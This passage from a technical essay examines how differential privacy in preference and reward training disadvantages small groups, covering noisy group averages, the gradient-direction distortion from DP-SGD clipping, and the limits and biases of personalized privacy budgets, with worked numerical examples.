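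A fair aggregation rule such as APPA's could get its figures in the same way, with rewards in place of counts. Suppose each member of a group reports one reward between 0 and 1. As with a count of votes, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.41 on the group's total is enough at ε = 1. The error in the average is this number divided by the size of the group:

| What the server reports at a total ε of 1 | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
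|---|---|---|
| One average, group size public | 0.028 | 0.00028 |
| One average, group size also protected | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 100 averages, group size public | 2.8 | 0.028 |

The second row is for a group with an average reward of 0.7 and splits the budget equally between the total and the group's size. For comparison, APPA left Gemma's worst-served country 0.018 below the average country. A single report could reliably show a gap of that size for a group of 5,000, but not for one of 50.

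Repeated reports are a bigger problem, since APPA updates its averages at every training step. If 100 reports share the privacy budget equally, the typical error for the small group is almost three times the full reward scale. Better privacy accounting would reduce this error, but the developer would probably still have to measure small groups rarely or merge them, which would hide any disagreement between the merged groups. PrivFairFL has been tried only on classifiers, so its effect on preference training is unknown.

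### Keeping the gradient's direction

Small groups also lose influence when DP-SGD clips their long gradients but not the majority's short ones, which changes the direction of the combined gradient. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, separated this change from the change in length. They trained digit classifiers without noise on data with few 8s. Accuracy on 8s was 93.5% when clipping affected only the length of the combined gradient, and 84.1% when it affected only the direction.

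Their remedy multiplies every gradient by the same factor, C/Z, where C is the usual cap and Z is meant to exceed the longest gradient. In the example of 100 users, with C = 0.5 and Z = 0.9, the majority's gradients shrink from 0.1 to 0.056 and the dissenters' from 0.9 to 0.5, so the two sides still balance. The reward margin stays at 2.2, whereas ordinary clipping raises it to 2.8.

Nobody knows the length of the longest gradient in advance, so the method adjusts Z during training. At each step it counts how many gradients exceed a threshold tied to Z, adds noise to the count, and uses the result to raise or lower Z. It still clips any gradient longer than Z to C. The count uses very little of the privacy budget. The method needs no group labels and has the same record-level guarantee as DP-SGD.

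| Group in the test data | No privacy | DP-SGD | Common scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 (ε = 5.9) | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Digit 8, about 1% of the data (ε = 5.9) | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Faces without glasses (ε = 2.5) | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Faces with glasses (ε = 2.5) | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

These are large improvements, but they don't require a new kind of training. Scaling by C/Z and clipping whatever exceeds Z gives exactly the same update as ordinary DP-SGD with a cap of Z and the step size multiplied by C/Z. Esipova and colleagues add a private way of finding a high enough cap. Their comparison with DP-SGD used one fixed cap for each dataset, so it doesn't show how much a better fixed cap would have achieved.

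A higher cap means more noise relative to the gradients, which usually harms small groups more. That may be why 8s still lost 19 points to privacy and 2s only 6. The experiments covered only classifiers. DPO would be a hard case because its gradients have no known maximum length. If a few records produced extremely long gradients, Z would have to be high, and the noise could overwhelm the gradients from all other records. Even if the method worked perfectly for preferences, it would only restore the non-private result, in which a policy trained at β = 0.5 favours A by 81 to 1.

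### Trading privacy for influence

All these methods give everyone the same ε, although some people care about privacy much more than others. With individual budgets, people who accept a higher ε can contribute more information. Cyffers and Ziani (2026), in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets*, examine how much this helps when the aim is to estimate an average. If person i chooses a budget of εᵢ, the best known method gives that person a weight of

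min(εᵢ, τ) / s, where s = Σ min(εⱼ, τ)

and adds Laplace noise with scale 1/s for values that span a range of 1. The cap τ stops people with very high budgets from dominating the result. One person's data can then shift the average by at most their weight, and the noise is large enough to give each of them the protection they asked for.

A simpler method picks one budget, drops everyone who wants stricter privacy and treats the rest equally. Cyffers and Ziani prove that its expected squared error is at most twice that of individual weights when some data are public and the rest have one budget. With two finite budgets, the limit is four times. With m different budgets and n people, it is m² or (1 + log₂ n)², whichever is smaller, and the ratio reaches at least m²/5 in some cases. So personal budgets usually offer little gain over a well-chosen common one, though the gain can grow when people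 want many different levels of privacy. These limits apply only to estimating averages. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for reward models, and the paper includes no preference training.

Both methods can badly distort the result if people's privacy choices depend on their preferences. Suppose the 90 users who prefer A choose ε = 1, while the 10 who prefer B choose ε = 0.1 because their opinion is unpopular. The best τ is 1, which gives the 10 a combined weight of 1.1% instead of 10%. Before noise, the estimated odds in favour of A are 90 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The simpler method drops the 10 entirely. Cyffers and Ziani assume that privacy choices are unrelated to the data, so their error formulas don't capture this bias.

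A person's choice of privacy budget can also reveal their preferences. The guarantee protects their data but treats their εᵢ as known to the developer, who could guess that someone asking for strict privacy prefers B. Protecting the choices too would remove the benefit of individual budgets, because everyone's budget would have to be at most twice the strictest one.

There is a reasonable case for letting people make this trade, since they choose freely and someone who doesn't mind sharing their taste in film reviews has no reason to accept a noisier model. The trade is much harder to defend when the preference itself makes disclosure dangerous. For the same influence, a member of the majority gives up very little by choosing a high ε, whereas a member of the religious community of 40 might risk being identified as someone who rejects a medical treatment.

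A developer could restore equal weights and stay within everyone's privacy budget, but would have to add enough noise to satisfy the strictest users. For the 100 users, the noise's standard deviation would rise from about 1.6 percentage points to 14. That loss of accuracy may not be worthwhile for film reviews. For questions on which unpopular views carry a real risk, a common budget seems fairer, and people could still decide how much a personal model on their own device learns about them.
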